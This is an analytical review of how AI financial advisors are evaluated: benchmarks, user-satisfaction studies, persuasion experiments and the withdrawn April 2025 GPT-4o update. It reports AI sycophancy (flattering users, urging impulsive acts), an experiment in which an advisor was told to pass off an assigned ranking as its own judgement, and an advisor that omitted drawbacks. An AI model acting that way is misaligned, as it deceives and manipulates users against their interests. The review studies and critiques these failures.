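Investors can also act against their own interests by buying and selling at bad times. According to Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2026* (2026), the average dollar in US funds earned 8.7% a year over ten years, while the funds returned 9.9%. The difference comes from when investors moved money in and out. Not all of it reflects mistakes, since some people withdraw money to pay a tax bill, for example. In US stock funds, investors earned 12.8% while the funds returned 13.3% (Morningstar, 2026), so real investors' choices are not always poor.

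### Ten people and ten stocks

Wang and colleagues gave ten participants a questionnaire about their finances, investment experience and attitudes to risk, following the FINRA and MiFID II suitability rules. The participants then used a trading simulator with the real share prices of ten large US companies from 6 August to 17 September 2025. The stocks ranged from steady, such as Procter & Gamble and Verizon, to volatile, such as Tesla. Each participant made 23 decisions about what to buy and saw how the growing portfolio performed.

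The participants made these decisions without discussing them with an advisor, and Wang and colleagues later simulated the conversations, including the client's words. Each conversation opens with a four-turn interview that puts the questionnaire answers into everyday language. Each decision then becomes an exchange in which three advisors recommend stocks and the client picks one and gives a reason. One advisor follows the formula described below, another favours stocks that have recently risen, and the third tries to avoid risk.

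Seven language models read these conversations along with price data for the previous seven days. Before each decision, they ranked the ten stocks from best to worst for that client, which produced 230 rankings per model.

Every option is a stock, so a model cannot recommend cash to the flat buyer. It could get full marks for ranking the ten stocks perfectly even though she should buy none of them. The benchmark can show which stocks fit a client better than others, but it does not test the more important decision of how much, if anything, to put into stocks.

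### Working backwards from choices to preferences

The formula gives each stock a utility, a number for how attractive it should be to a particular client:

utility = return − λ × variance − γ × drawdown

Variance measures how much the stock's returns fluctuated, and drawdown is the stock's largest fall from a peak. Wang and colleagues calculate all three quantities over the previous seven days and standardize them across the ten stocks, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The weights λ and γ represent how much the client dislikes fluctuations and falls.

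Suppose stock A has risen quickly but unsteadily, while stock B has risen slightly but steadily. A bold client has weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and a cautious client has weights of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Stock | Return | Variance | Drawdown | Utility for the bold client | Utility for the cautious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

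For the bold client, A's utility is 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.80, so A ranks above B. The cautious client's larger weights reverse the order. B's variance and drawdown are below average, so both penalties are negative and subtracting them raises B's utility.

Wang and colleagues inferred these weights through inverse optimization rather than asking participants for them. This method starts with a person's choices and finds preferences that would make those choices the best, or nearly the best. According to the survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021), researchers can also use it to infer investors' risk tolerance from their portfolios, if the portfolios are close to optimal.

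People sometimes choose a stock that isn't their best option, so the method assigns each choice a probability:

probability of choosing a stock = e^(its utility) / sum of e^(utility) over all ten stocks

If A and B were the only stocks, the bold client would buy B 41% of the time and the cautious client 80% of the time. A single purchase of B is therefore about twice as likely to come from the cautious client, and three in a row are about seven times as likely. The full method searches all possible weights for the pair that makes a participant's 23 choices most probable. It also penalizes large weights so that a few purchases don't lead to strong conclusions.

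### Scoring a ranking

The utility score is a version of nDCG that uses the inferred utilities in place of later purchases. The first stock on a model's list gets full weight, the second 63%, the third 50%, and later stocks progressively less. The evaluator multiplies each stock's utility by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order.

If three stocks have utilities of 3, 2 and 0, the best order gives 3 + 0.63 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.26. Swapping the top two gives 3.89, for a score of 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91. Even the reverse order, the worst possible, scores 0.65, so a utility score of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks.

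Wang and colleagues use two other kinds of measure. The hit rate is the share of decisions in which the model's top-ranked stock was the one the participant bought. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score that is 1 if the model ranked the purchased stock first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings of stocks pair by pair. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

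| Model | Utility score | Bought stock ranked first | Tau with utility | Tau with recent returns | Tau with low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
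| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama-3.3-70B's rankings came closest to the inferred utilities, but it ranked the purchased stock first in only 36% of decisions. XuanYuan3, a Llama model with extra training on financial text, ranked it first in 54% but shared the lowest utility score. The utility scores are close together partly because a random ranking scores 0.73. If a random ranking scored 0 and the best ranking 1, Llama-3.3-70B would score 0.89 and XuanYuan3 0.70.

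Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between giving rational advice and matching what users choose. The models at the two extremes fit that pattern, but GPT-4o equalled GPT-5.2 on utility and ranked the purchased stock first 42% of the time, against 29% for GPT-5.2. Across the seven models, the correlation between utility score and hit rate is about −0.5, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

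Random order is also the only baseline. The conversations list the client's earlier purchases, so a program that always recommended the last stock she bought might achieve a high hit rate without analyzing her preferences. Without a comparison to such a program, it is hard to judge how good 54% is.

The figure of 0.73 for random order doesn't follow from the published formula either. Standardized values average zero, so the ten stocks' utilities also average zero, and a random ranking should score about zero. Wang and colleagues must have rescaled the negative utilities in a way they don't describe. For ten utilities spread like a bell curve, replacing the negative ones with zero would give random order a score of about 0.62, while raising all ten until the lowest is zero would give about 0.82. Absolute scores on this benchmark therefore shouldn't be compared with nDCG scores from other studies.

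### What the conversation history adds

To find out whether models learn about a client over time, Wang and colleagues compared their utility scores with and without the earlier conversation. The models fell into three groups:

- GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B scored higher with the history. For the first two, most of the gain came in the first ten decisions. Wang and colleagues call this group adaptive advisors.
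- GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same either way, which suggests that they relied on the latest market data.
- Qwen2.5-72B and XuanYuan3 scored lower with the history. These were also the two models that best matched what participants bought, and Wang and colleagues call them behavioural overfitters, meaning that they copied noise in the client's choices.

The third group's low utility scores after reading the clients' histories are a fault only if the utility ranking is a better guide to the clients' interests than their own purchases are. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether those purchases were mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, they liken XuanYuan3 to "a seasoned human consultant" who respects investors' pragmatic preferences.

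Evaluators should also be cautious about Llama's result. Llama had the best score for fitting each client's preferences, but it gained almost nothing from reading what the client had said and done. Its rankings followed recent returns almost exactly as closely as they followed utility, so it could have earned its score largely by putting the previous week's best performers first.

### How much of the utility ranking is personal

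For every model in the table, the tau with utility and the tau with recent returns are within 0.03 of each other. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rising market, in which the stocks with the highest recent returns also tend to have the highest utility. Their method also contributes, because the penalty on large weights pulls λ and γ towards zero, and when both are zero, a stock's utility is its recent return. If a participant's 23 choices reveal little about her attitude to risk, her "rational" ranking will therefore favour the stocks with the highest returns over the last week.

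A week of returns is very weak evidence about a stock's prospects. If a stock's annual volatility is 30%, its average daily return over seven days has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. An expected return of 10% a year is only about 0.04 points a day, so the standard error is nearly 20 times as large as the return an investor wants to estimate. The formula could rank stocks sensibly if it used better forecasts of return and risk, but with only seven days of returns, its rankings mostly reflect luck.

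The weights are also imprecise. If participants were about equally likely to choose any of the stocks, a weight estimated from 23 choices would have a standard error of at least 1/√23, or 0.21. Stocks that fluctuate more tend to have larger falls, which makes it harder to separate λ from γ. With a correlation of 0.8 between variance and drawdown, that minimum would rise to 0.35, and the bold client's λ of 0.2 could easily be mistaken for the cautious client's 0.8. The penalty makes the estimates vary less, but only by moving them towards zero.

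Wang and colleagues assume that each participant's weights stay constant throughout the experiment. This is reasonable over six weeks, since Sahm found that risk tolerance barely changes even after major life events. Their assumption that a purchase depends only on the stock's own return, variance and drawdown is harder to defend. A participant who buys Procter & Gamble because she uses its detergent will look cautious, and one who buys Tesla on Monday and Verizon on Tuesday to spread her risk will look inconsistent, because the formula leaves out what she already owns.

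The utility ranking thus comes from the same noisy purchases that it is supposed to improve on. This scoring is less circular than L-PPR's, because the choices came from people rather than from the system under test. However, the weights for a participant's first decision depend on all 23 of her choices, including the later ones. The models also read recommendations from an advisor that followed the utility formula, so they could raise their scores by agreeing with that advisor instead of working out what the client wanted.

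### When people repeat their mistakes

More data would make the weights more precise, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it. A participant who buys Tesla every day may enjoy risk, or she may want safety and wrongly believe that Tesla is safe. Both explanations predict the same purchases, so more purchases of the same kind can't show which is right.

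Armstrong and Mindermann show that researchers can't infer people's preferences from their behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation, a common method in science, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that people always do what they want and never make mistakes. Another is that they want the opposite of what they do and always fail. To rule these out, researchers have to assume something about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and they can't get that assumption from observing behaviour.

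Wang and colleagues assume that mistakes are random and so tend to cancel out over many decisions, but repeated mistakes don't. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. If those workers put their retirement savings into that stock, inverse optimization would classify them as risk-seeking, when many of them are trying to avoid risk. Asking them how risky they think the stock is would reveal the error. According to *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025), researchers have done little to validate these methods on real investors.

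### A profile that people recognize

Wang and colleagues checked the inferred weights with the participants. Financial experts turned each participant's weights into a short description of that person's risk tolerance, and participants rated how well it reflected their reasoning and emotions when they chose stocks. Ratings averaged 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 9 and varied little. Many studies don't make such a check, and a low average would have been a serious warning.

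A high average is less informative, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect). Most investors would probably give a good rating to "You want growth, but large losses make you uncomfortable." Nobody rated a description written for someone else, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.8 average was due to personalization.

People can also fail to notice when someone misreports their financial choices to them. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked 98 people to build imaginary pension portfolios from lists of funds. They secretly replaced one fund, showed each participant the altered portfolio seconds later and asked for the reasons behind it. Overall, participants noticed at most 37.2% of the swaps. When the new fund was much riskier or safer than the original, they noticed between 34% and 50%.

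False information can change preferences too. In *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) had 240 people choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. When the researchers showed some of them the opposite of their earlier choices and asked them to confirm, their preferences moved towards the false record. The false record also affected their choices when they saw the gambles a third time. An expert's written description might influence participants in the same way, though neither experiment tested written profiles.

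Wang and colleagues could run a stronger check by giving each participant two descriptions, their own and another participant's, without saying which is which. If people rated both at about 7.8, the ratings would not support the inferred weights. They could also infer the weights from a participant's first 12 decisions and test whether they predict the other 11 better than recent returns alone do. That test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description, but it would only show that the weights predict behaviour, not that following them would serve the client.

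### Why several references are better than one

Wang and colleagues argue that no single reference can identify a good advisor, because an advisor that follows a formula may ignore what the client wants, and one that copies her purchases may repeat her mistakes. The benchmark has separate rankings for purchases, inferred utilities, recent returns and low risk. When a model departs from the client's choices, an evaluator can use these rankings to check whether it favoured recent returns or misestimated her attitude to risk.

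The results support this argument even though the utility ranking is flawed. XuanYuan3 would be the best advisor if judged by hit rate alone, and Llama would be if judged by utility alone. Only the separate comparison with recent returns shows that Llama's apparent skill at fitting clients may be momentum chasing.

Choukhmane and colleagues also used several references in their study of GPT-5.2. They compared its advice with people's current behaviour, with the optimal plan from life cycle theory, and with what the model recommended when researchers wrote a fuller, more structured prompt. The third comparison helps to show whether bad advice comes from the model or from facts the client left out, which the other two cannot do.

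Adding references doesn't settle which one to follow when they conflict. Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to find out what serves people, including looking at what they choose when there is no default, what experienced people choose, what people say they want and what well-informed people choose. They consider all six imperfect. They would have governments advise people only where the measures tend to agree, and let people decide for themselves where the measures conflict.

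An AI advisor can't always withdraw like this, because the client has asked for a recommendation. But it can tell her that her past purchases and her stated goals suggest different portfolios, and ask which she wants to follow. An evaluator can use the same distinction when scoring. Where all the references favour the same stock, almost any competent model will get the decision right, so its score reveals little about its priorities. Decisions where utility and recent returns disagree distinguish an advisor that understands its client from one that chases momentum. Wang and colleagues already have the rankings needed to score those decisions separately.

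## A laboratory study in which users could not tell better advice from worse

*Conv-FinRe* can't measure satisfaction, because its participants chose their stocks without talking to an advisor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues had people discuss stocks with an AI advisor, then compared their decisions with an expert's and asked how satisfied they were. The study appeared in 2025 at SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation. Users were about equally satisfied with an advisor that seemed to improve their decisions and one that didn't. They were also more willing to use a cheerful advisor than a careful one, although people who used the careful one made slightly better decisions. The sample was small, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

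### Investing as Jason Matthews

Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 64 people from universities in Britain and Japan and analyzed the results of 60. Each participant played one of three fictional investors created with the help of financial experts: one who wanted growth, one who wanted a safe income and one who liked taking risks. The safe-income investor, Jason Matthews, is 30, married, without children, and works in IT at an insurance company.

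The advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024. It first interviewed the participant, and a language model summarized the answers into a profile. The participant then discussed four stocks with the advisor, one at a time, ranked the stocks by likelihood of purchase, and rated the advisor. Only the personalized versions of the advisor, not the baseline, could use the profile during these discussions.

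Each participant tried two versions of the advisor. Some compared the baseline with a personalized version, and others compared two personalized versions, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious one.

Role-play makes it possible for an expert to rank stocks for Jason, because his preferences are written down, whereas nobody knows the correct ranking for a real client. But participants rate the advisor on someone else's behalf and lose nothing if it misleads them. The interview results could also be either better or worse than they would be with real clients. A participant can look up what Jason wants, while a real client may not have decided, but the participant may also misunderstand a preference that a real client would know well.

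### How much the advisor learned

Elicitation accuracy is the share of the investor's preferences that the advisor captured. Jason, an investor on Takayanagi and colleagues' poster, has three preferences: value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the company earns or owns), regular dividends, and defensive companies, which hold up when the economy weakens. An advisor that captured two of these would score 0.67. Human annotators checked the advisor's profiles against the answer key, and financial experts did the same interviewing task for comparison.

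| Investor | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Safe income | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Risk-taking | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The model matched the expert on one investor and came close on another. For the risk-taker it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options for each preference. The expert scored 0.89 for the same investor, so an interview could reveal what this investor wanted. A company that published only the average of 0.70 would hide its advisor's failure with one type of client.

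Some of the errors came from the participants. One asked for stocks that don't depend on the economic cycle, then showed interest in "consumer discretionary" companies, which sell things people cut back on in a recession. Another wanted high future growth but chose value stocks when asked about style.

The model made different mistakes. One user asked for aggressive growth and was happy to take risks, but the model recommended steady companies that pay dividends because the user had earlier mentioned liking stable companies. When a user hesitated between growth and value, the model sometimes picked one without checking. Bakshi and colleagues found that asking a clarifying question almost eliminated such errors, though their clients were scripted and knew exactly what they meant. A participant who doesn't know what "value stock" means would need an explanation before the question could help.

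### Marking a ranking of four stocks

To measure decision quality, Takayanagi and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each participant's ranking and the expert's. It compares the position of each stock in the two lists:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (n × (n² − 1))

With four stocks, n × (n² − 1) = 4 × 15 = 60, so the correlation is 1 minus one-tenth of the sum. Jason's expert ranked Coca-Cola first, then Walmart, JPMorgan Chase and Amazon.

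| Participant's ranking for Jason | Sum of squared differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, Walmart, JPMorgan, Amazon | 0 | 1.0 |
| Walmart, Coca-Cola, JPMorgan, Amazon | 2 | 0.8 |
| Coca-Cola, Amazon, Walmart, JPMorgan | 6 | 0.4 |
| Amazon, Coca-Cola, Walmart, JPMorgan | 12 | −0.2 |
| Amazon, JPMorgan, Walmart, Coca-Cola | 20 | −1.0 |

In the second row, two adjacent stocks have swapped places. Each is one position away from where the expert put it, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Swapping the bottom two stocks would also give 0.8, although it would not affect a client who buys only her first choice. Random rankings have an average correlation of zero.

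The correlation measures participants' decisions, which are only indirect evidence of how good the advice was. If a participant misunderstood a sound explanation, that would count against the advisor. Participants ranked the stocks only after the discussions, so the study can't show how much any one person's ranking changed.

### Better decisions and similar satisfaction

| Advisor | Correlation with the expert's ranking | Satisfaction (1–7) |
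|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.11 | 5.35 |
| Personalized | 0.31 | 5.69 |
| Personalized, extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 |
| Personalized, conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 |

Personalization raised the average correlation from 0.11 to 0.31. That is still low, since a client who follows the expert's order but moves the worst stock up to second place gets 0.4. The personalized advisor's users averaged 0.48 when the interview had gone well (elicitation accuracy of at least 0.5) and −0.23 when it had not. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an advisor with a wrong profile is worse than one with no profile.

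That conclusion is based on only a few people. If 0.31 is the average for everyone who used the personalized advisor, about 76% of the interviews must have gone well, because 0.76 × 0.48 + 0.24 × (−0.23) = 0.31. With about 30 people in this comparison, roughly seven had bad interviews. The average of seven random rankings has a standard error of 0.22, so −0.23 is not clearly worse than guessing, or than the baseline's 0.11.

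The gap of 0.71 between good and bad interviews is almost three times its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove that the wrong profile caused the bad decisions. A participant who confuses growth with value will mislead the advisor and may also rank the stocks badly even without its help. Bad interviews were probably most common for the risk-taking investor, whose four stocks may have been harder to rank. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants an advisor with a wrong profile.

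Satisfaction was 0.34 points higher with the personalized advisor than with the baseline (p = 0.116). If the two versions were equally satisfying, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost 12% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. Judging from the p-value, the true difference is probably between −0.1 and 0.8 points, so users may have noticed the improvement quite well or not at all. Takayanagi and colleagues say that users can't distinguish good advice from bad, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

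### Seven statements about the advisor

Participants rated the advisor by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Statement in brief |
|---|---|
| Perceived personalization | It understands "my needs" |
| Emotional trust | The user is comfortable depending on it |
| Trust in competence | It knows the stock well |
| Intention to use | The user would accept its help |
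| Perceived usefulness | Its suggestions were good |
| Overall satisfaction | The user is satisfied on the whole |
| Information provision | It supplies the necessary facts about finance |

Users could judge whether the suggestions were good only if they knew the expert's ranking or could work it out. Even "my needs" is ambiguous, since the needs were Jason's.

This questionnaire is more informative than L-PPR's single satisfaction score, because readers can see the statements and compare the answers. But it uses only one statement to measure overall satisfaction, and users rated each advisor only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same rating a week later.

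Personalization significantly improved only one of the seven ratings, the one for information provision. Takayanagi and colleagues compared two pairs of advisors on all seven statements, once for all participants and once for those whose interviews had gone well, which makes 28 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 28 tests would produce an average of 1.4 false positives if there were no real differences, and only a handful of the results were significant. The tests overlap, so the exact risk is hard to calculate, but any single positive result is weak evidence until another study repeats it.

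### The cheerful advisor and the careful one

The abstract gives the most attention to the persona comparison. It reports that users preferred the extroverted advisor and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice. The rankings made by users of the extroverted advisor had an average correlation of 0.12 with the expert's, about the same as the baseline, compared with 0.26 for users of the conscientious advisor. Yet Takayanagi and colleagues found that intention to use was almost 12% higher for the extroverted advisor. Emotional trust was also higher, but the difference was significant in only one subgroup.

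The detailed results do not support the rest of the abstract's claim. Satisfaction averaged 5.58 for the extroverted advisor and 5.27 for the conscientious one, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.179). The poster presents it as a 5.88% increase and omits the p-value. The table of decision quality doesn't mark the 0.14 gap between the personas as significant either. That gap would have a standard error of 0.15 if participants' rankings varied as much as random rankings do and about 30 people used both advisors. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 270 people.

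The evidence that users liked the extroverted advisor more is modest, and the evidence that it led to worse decisions is weaker. Both claims would have to be true for users to have preferred the worse advisor.

Takayanagi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They analyzed the sentiment of the advisors' replies and found that the extroverted advisor used more positive wording. In their account, it emphasized a stock's attractions and left out drawbacks that mattered to the investor. For example, an advisor might tell Jason about Amazon's fast-growing cloud business without mentioning that Amazon's sales may suffer in a recession. He would enjoy the conversation but leave with a worse idea of what to buy.

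However, sentiment scores measure tone, and a cheerful reply can still contain every relevant warning. A more direct test would list the drawbacks that matter for each investor and count how many the advisor mentioned. If the explanation is right, developers could keep the friendly tone and require the advisor to state the main drawbacks. If they instead trained the advisor on users' approval, it might learn to omit the drawbacks.

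### Persuasion that users' ratings do not reveal

No direct replication with a stronger model, or with clients investing their own money, appears to have been published. The closest later study, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), used GPT-5.4 as the advisor and recruited 240 American adults with stock market experience, 92% of whom owned shares. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies, discussed them with the advisor and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymized, and the money was hypothetical.

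The researchers assigned the advisor's ranking regardless of its analysis, rotating through all six possible rankings, and told the model to present the assigned one as its own judgement. The advisor then defended that ranking in six stages, using only facts that participants could see. For half of the participants, it also tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. ChatGPT's personal finance feature could do something similar with the facts it stores.

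| | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the advisor's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Response quality (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Rightness of the ranking (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Willingness to return (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal arguments changed many more rankings, but participants rated the advisor about the same. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a sizeable difference in ratings, which the laboratory study had too few participants to do. For six of the seven ratings of the advisor, they ruled out a difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations, or about half a point for response quality. The exception was likeability, which may have fallen slightly. The researchers chose the 0.4 limit after collecting the data, so the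 test is exploratory.

An advisor defending an arbitrary ranking scored almost 6 out of 7 for the quality of its responses, so a high rating is possible even when the recommendation was fixed before the conversation began. The score doesn't prove that participants accepted bad advice, because Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that a reasonable person could rank in any order. Participants did notice that the advisor had influenced them, but the researchers learned this from a question about influence, not from the questions about quality and trust.

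People who initially disagreed most with the advisor also moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had more room to move, though they rated that ranking as less right. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29) and gained more confidence in their own rankings. Personal arguments did not change how likely participants said they were to invest in the advisor's top-ranked stock, so the effect on rankings might not carry over to purchases.

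### The same recommendation in three styles

Ratings can also change when the recommendation stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote advice for eight financial situations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, numbers, main reasons and direction of the recommendation constant across the three styles. They showed 285 American adults the advice with the correct source label, the wrong one or none.

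Style affected participants' judgments of the message and its safety more consistently than the labels did. The labels mainly affected how knowledgeable the source seemed. In a separate task, participants ranked all three styles for a new situation and liked the planner's best, even without a label. A language model can easily imitate that style without having a planner's training or legal duties. A company could raise its advisor's ratings by rewriting its answers in that style.

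Kapadia and colleagues could predict most of the variation in trust (76%) and in willingness to follow the advice (83%) from participants' other ratings. Style, labels and the type of situation explained only 10% to 15% of the variation on their own. Participants gave all of these ratings at the same time, after reading the same text, so some of the agreement between ratings may come from the halo effect that Müller and colleagues found among their crowd workers. Participants also read short texts about a fictional person's problem instead of having a conversation.

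### Does a friendly personality matter?

In later persona experiments, people consistently noticed an advisor's manner, but results were mixed on whether it changed what they did. Besides personal arguments, Rahman and colleagues tested an advisor that adapted its writing to each participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis for extroverts. Participants noticed the adaptation, but it had no clear effect on their rankings or on any rating of the advisor.

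Warmth can even make an advisor less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided on a budget for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' recommendation. In some conversations it used a warm tone, opening with praise for the question and adding emojis. When its arguments weren't tailored to the participant's background, the warm version was less persuasive than the neutral one, but warmth had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. Most participants who had first sided with the experts switched after talking to the assistant, whatever its tone.

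Two experiments on charitable giving also found that higher ratings did not come with larger donations. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked to one of eight chatbots with different personalities. They considered the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind of advisor changed how much people donated when real money was at stake.

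These studies weaken the idea that a cheerful personality generally leads people to worse decisions. But their advisors differed from the one in the laboratory study. Yazan and colleagues gave every version of their assistant the same arguments, so the warm one could not become more persuasive by leaving out drawbacks. The extroverted advisor in the laboratory study could choose what to mention, which may be why its users made worse decisions, if they really did.

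The model's age affects some of the laboratory study's findings more than others. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in the interview, such as recommending dividend stocks to someone who had just asked for aggressive growth. But a newer model would not make users better judges of financial advice, and they might find the remaining mistakes harder to spot because a stronger model can explain a bad recommendation more convincingly.

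### When the market rates the advisor

Real clients also know whether they have made money. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) tested how people respond to this information. Participants decided how much to invest through an automated advisor after reading how thoroughly its quality had been checked. The checks had almost no effect on trust or on the amount invested. When participants learned that the investment had succeeded, their trust rose sharply, even though the researchers had told them that market movements were partly responsible.

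Satisfaction may respond to results in a similar way. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments with 1,176 participants, whose pay depended on their decisions. It reports that people were consistently more satisfied with recommendations from ChatGPT than with those from a financial professional, and followed them more often. This preference weakened when participants could see interim investment results, which distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. When participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. A satisfaction score therefore depends partly on when the evaluator asks, and high satisfaction among people assigned to an AI advisor doesn't mean that others would choose one.

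*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, gave advice to the bank's customers and measured whether they followed it, but not how satisfied they were.

*Consumers rate AI higher than their financial advisor* (2026), a report on a consumer survey by the research firm STRAT7, puts satisfaction at 76% for ChatGPT and 72% for paid advisors. It doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who rated each source, so the comparison can't count as evidence that ChatGPT satisfies people more. Other published figures also cast doubt on the survey's results. FinTech Global's *STRAT7 study finds UK savers invest £2,350 on average using AI advice* gives 67% for AI-based investment advice, which may come from a different question. STRAT7 also says that 72% of people have never asked AI a financial question, while Research Live's *Study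 explores use of AI for financial information* reports that 55% of the 1,000 British adults surveyed use AI for financial advice at least sometimes.

Even if the method were documented, the two percentages would be hard to compare. People who pay hundreds of pounds for advice probably expect more than people who get an answer for free, and they may ask about harder problems.

### Testing the questionnaire on bad advice

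Before using satisfaction to choose between advisors, a company could check whether its questionnaire can detect bad advice. It could randomly give half of its test users an advisor with their correct profile and the other half an advisor with a different client's profile, keeping the model and tone the same. Experts would confirm that the second group had received worse recommendations. Random assignment would also let the test show whether bad elicitation harms decisions. The test should use imaginary money, and the company should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

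If ratings vary as much as they seem to have done in the laboratory study, such a test would need about 95 people, each rating both advisors, to detect a difference of 0.34 points four times out of five. It would need more people if each person rated only one advisor. Participants should rank the investments before and after the conversation, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' study, so that the company can see how far and in which direction the advisor changed their rankings.

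If users are equally satisfied with both advisors, the company can still use the questionnaire to find out whether either one is confusing, slow or annoying, but it should not use the questionnaire to decide which gives better advice.

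## Training on user approval: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

A satisfaction score can do more harm when a company also trains its system to raise the score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

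GPT-4o was a general-purpose chatbot, not a financial product, and neither of OpenAI's two statements on the incident mentions investment advice. But people also ask such chatbots about money. In *AI Sycophancy*, an article for a research group at MIT, LaMontagne gives the example of a user with a risky business idea and writes that the updated model would find a way to agree with them.

### From release to withdrawal

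OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

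OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring each response with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the weights or an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

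Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which the company later called the wrong decision.

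The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because training had already rewarded what the test measured, as with L-PPR's alignment score. Good ratings from users therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked.

### How a rising score can lower quality

Suppose that users' scores for an answer are the sum of its quality and its charm. Quality is how good the advice is, and charm is everything else that makes people like an answer. Across the answers a model might give, quality has a variance of 1, charm has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The variance of the score is then 5, and a standard formula gives the quality that a developer can expect to gain with each extra point of score:

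gain in quality per point = covariance of quality and score / variance of score = 1/5 = 0.2

The other 0.8 of each point is charm. Charm dominates because it varies more, even though the score counts both equally.

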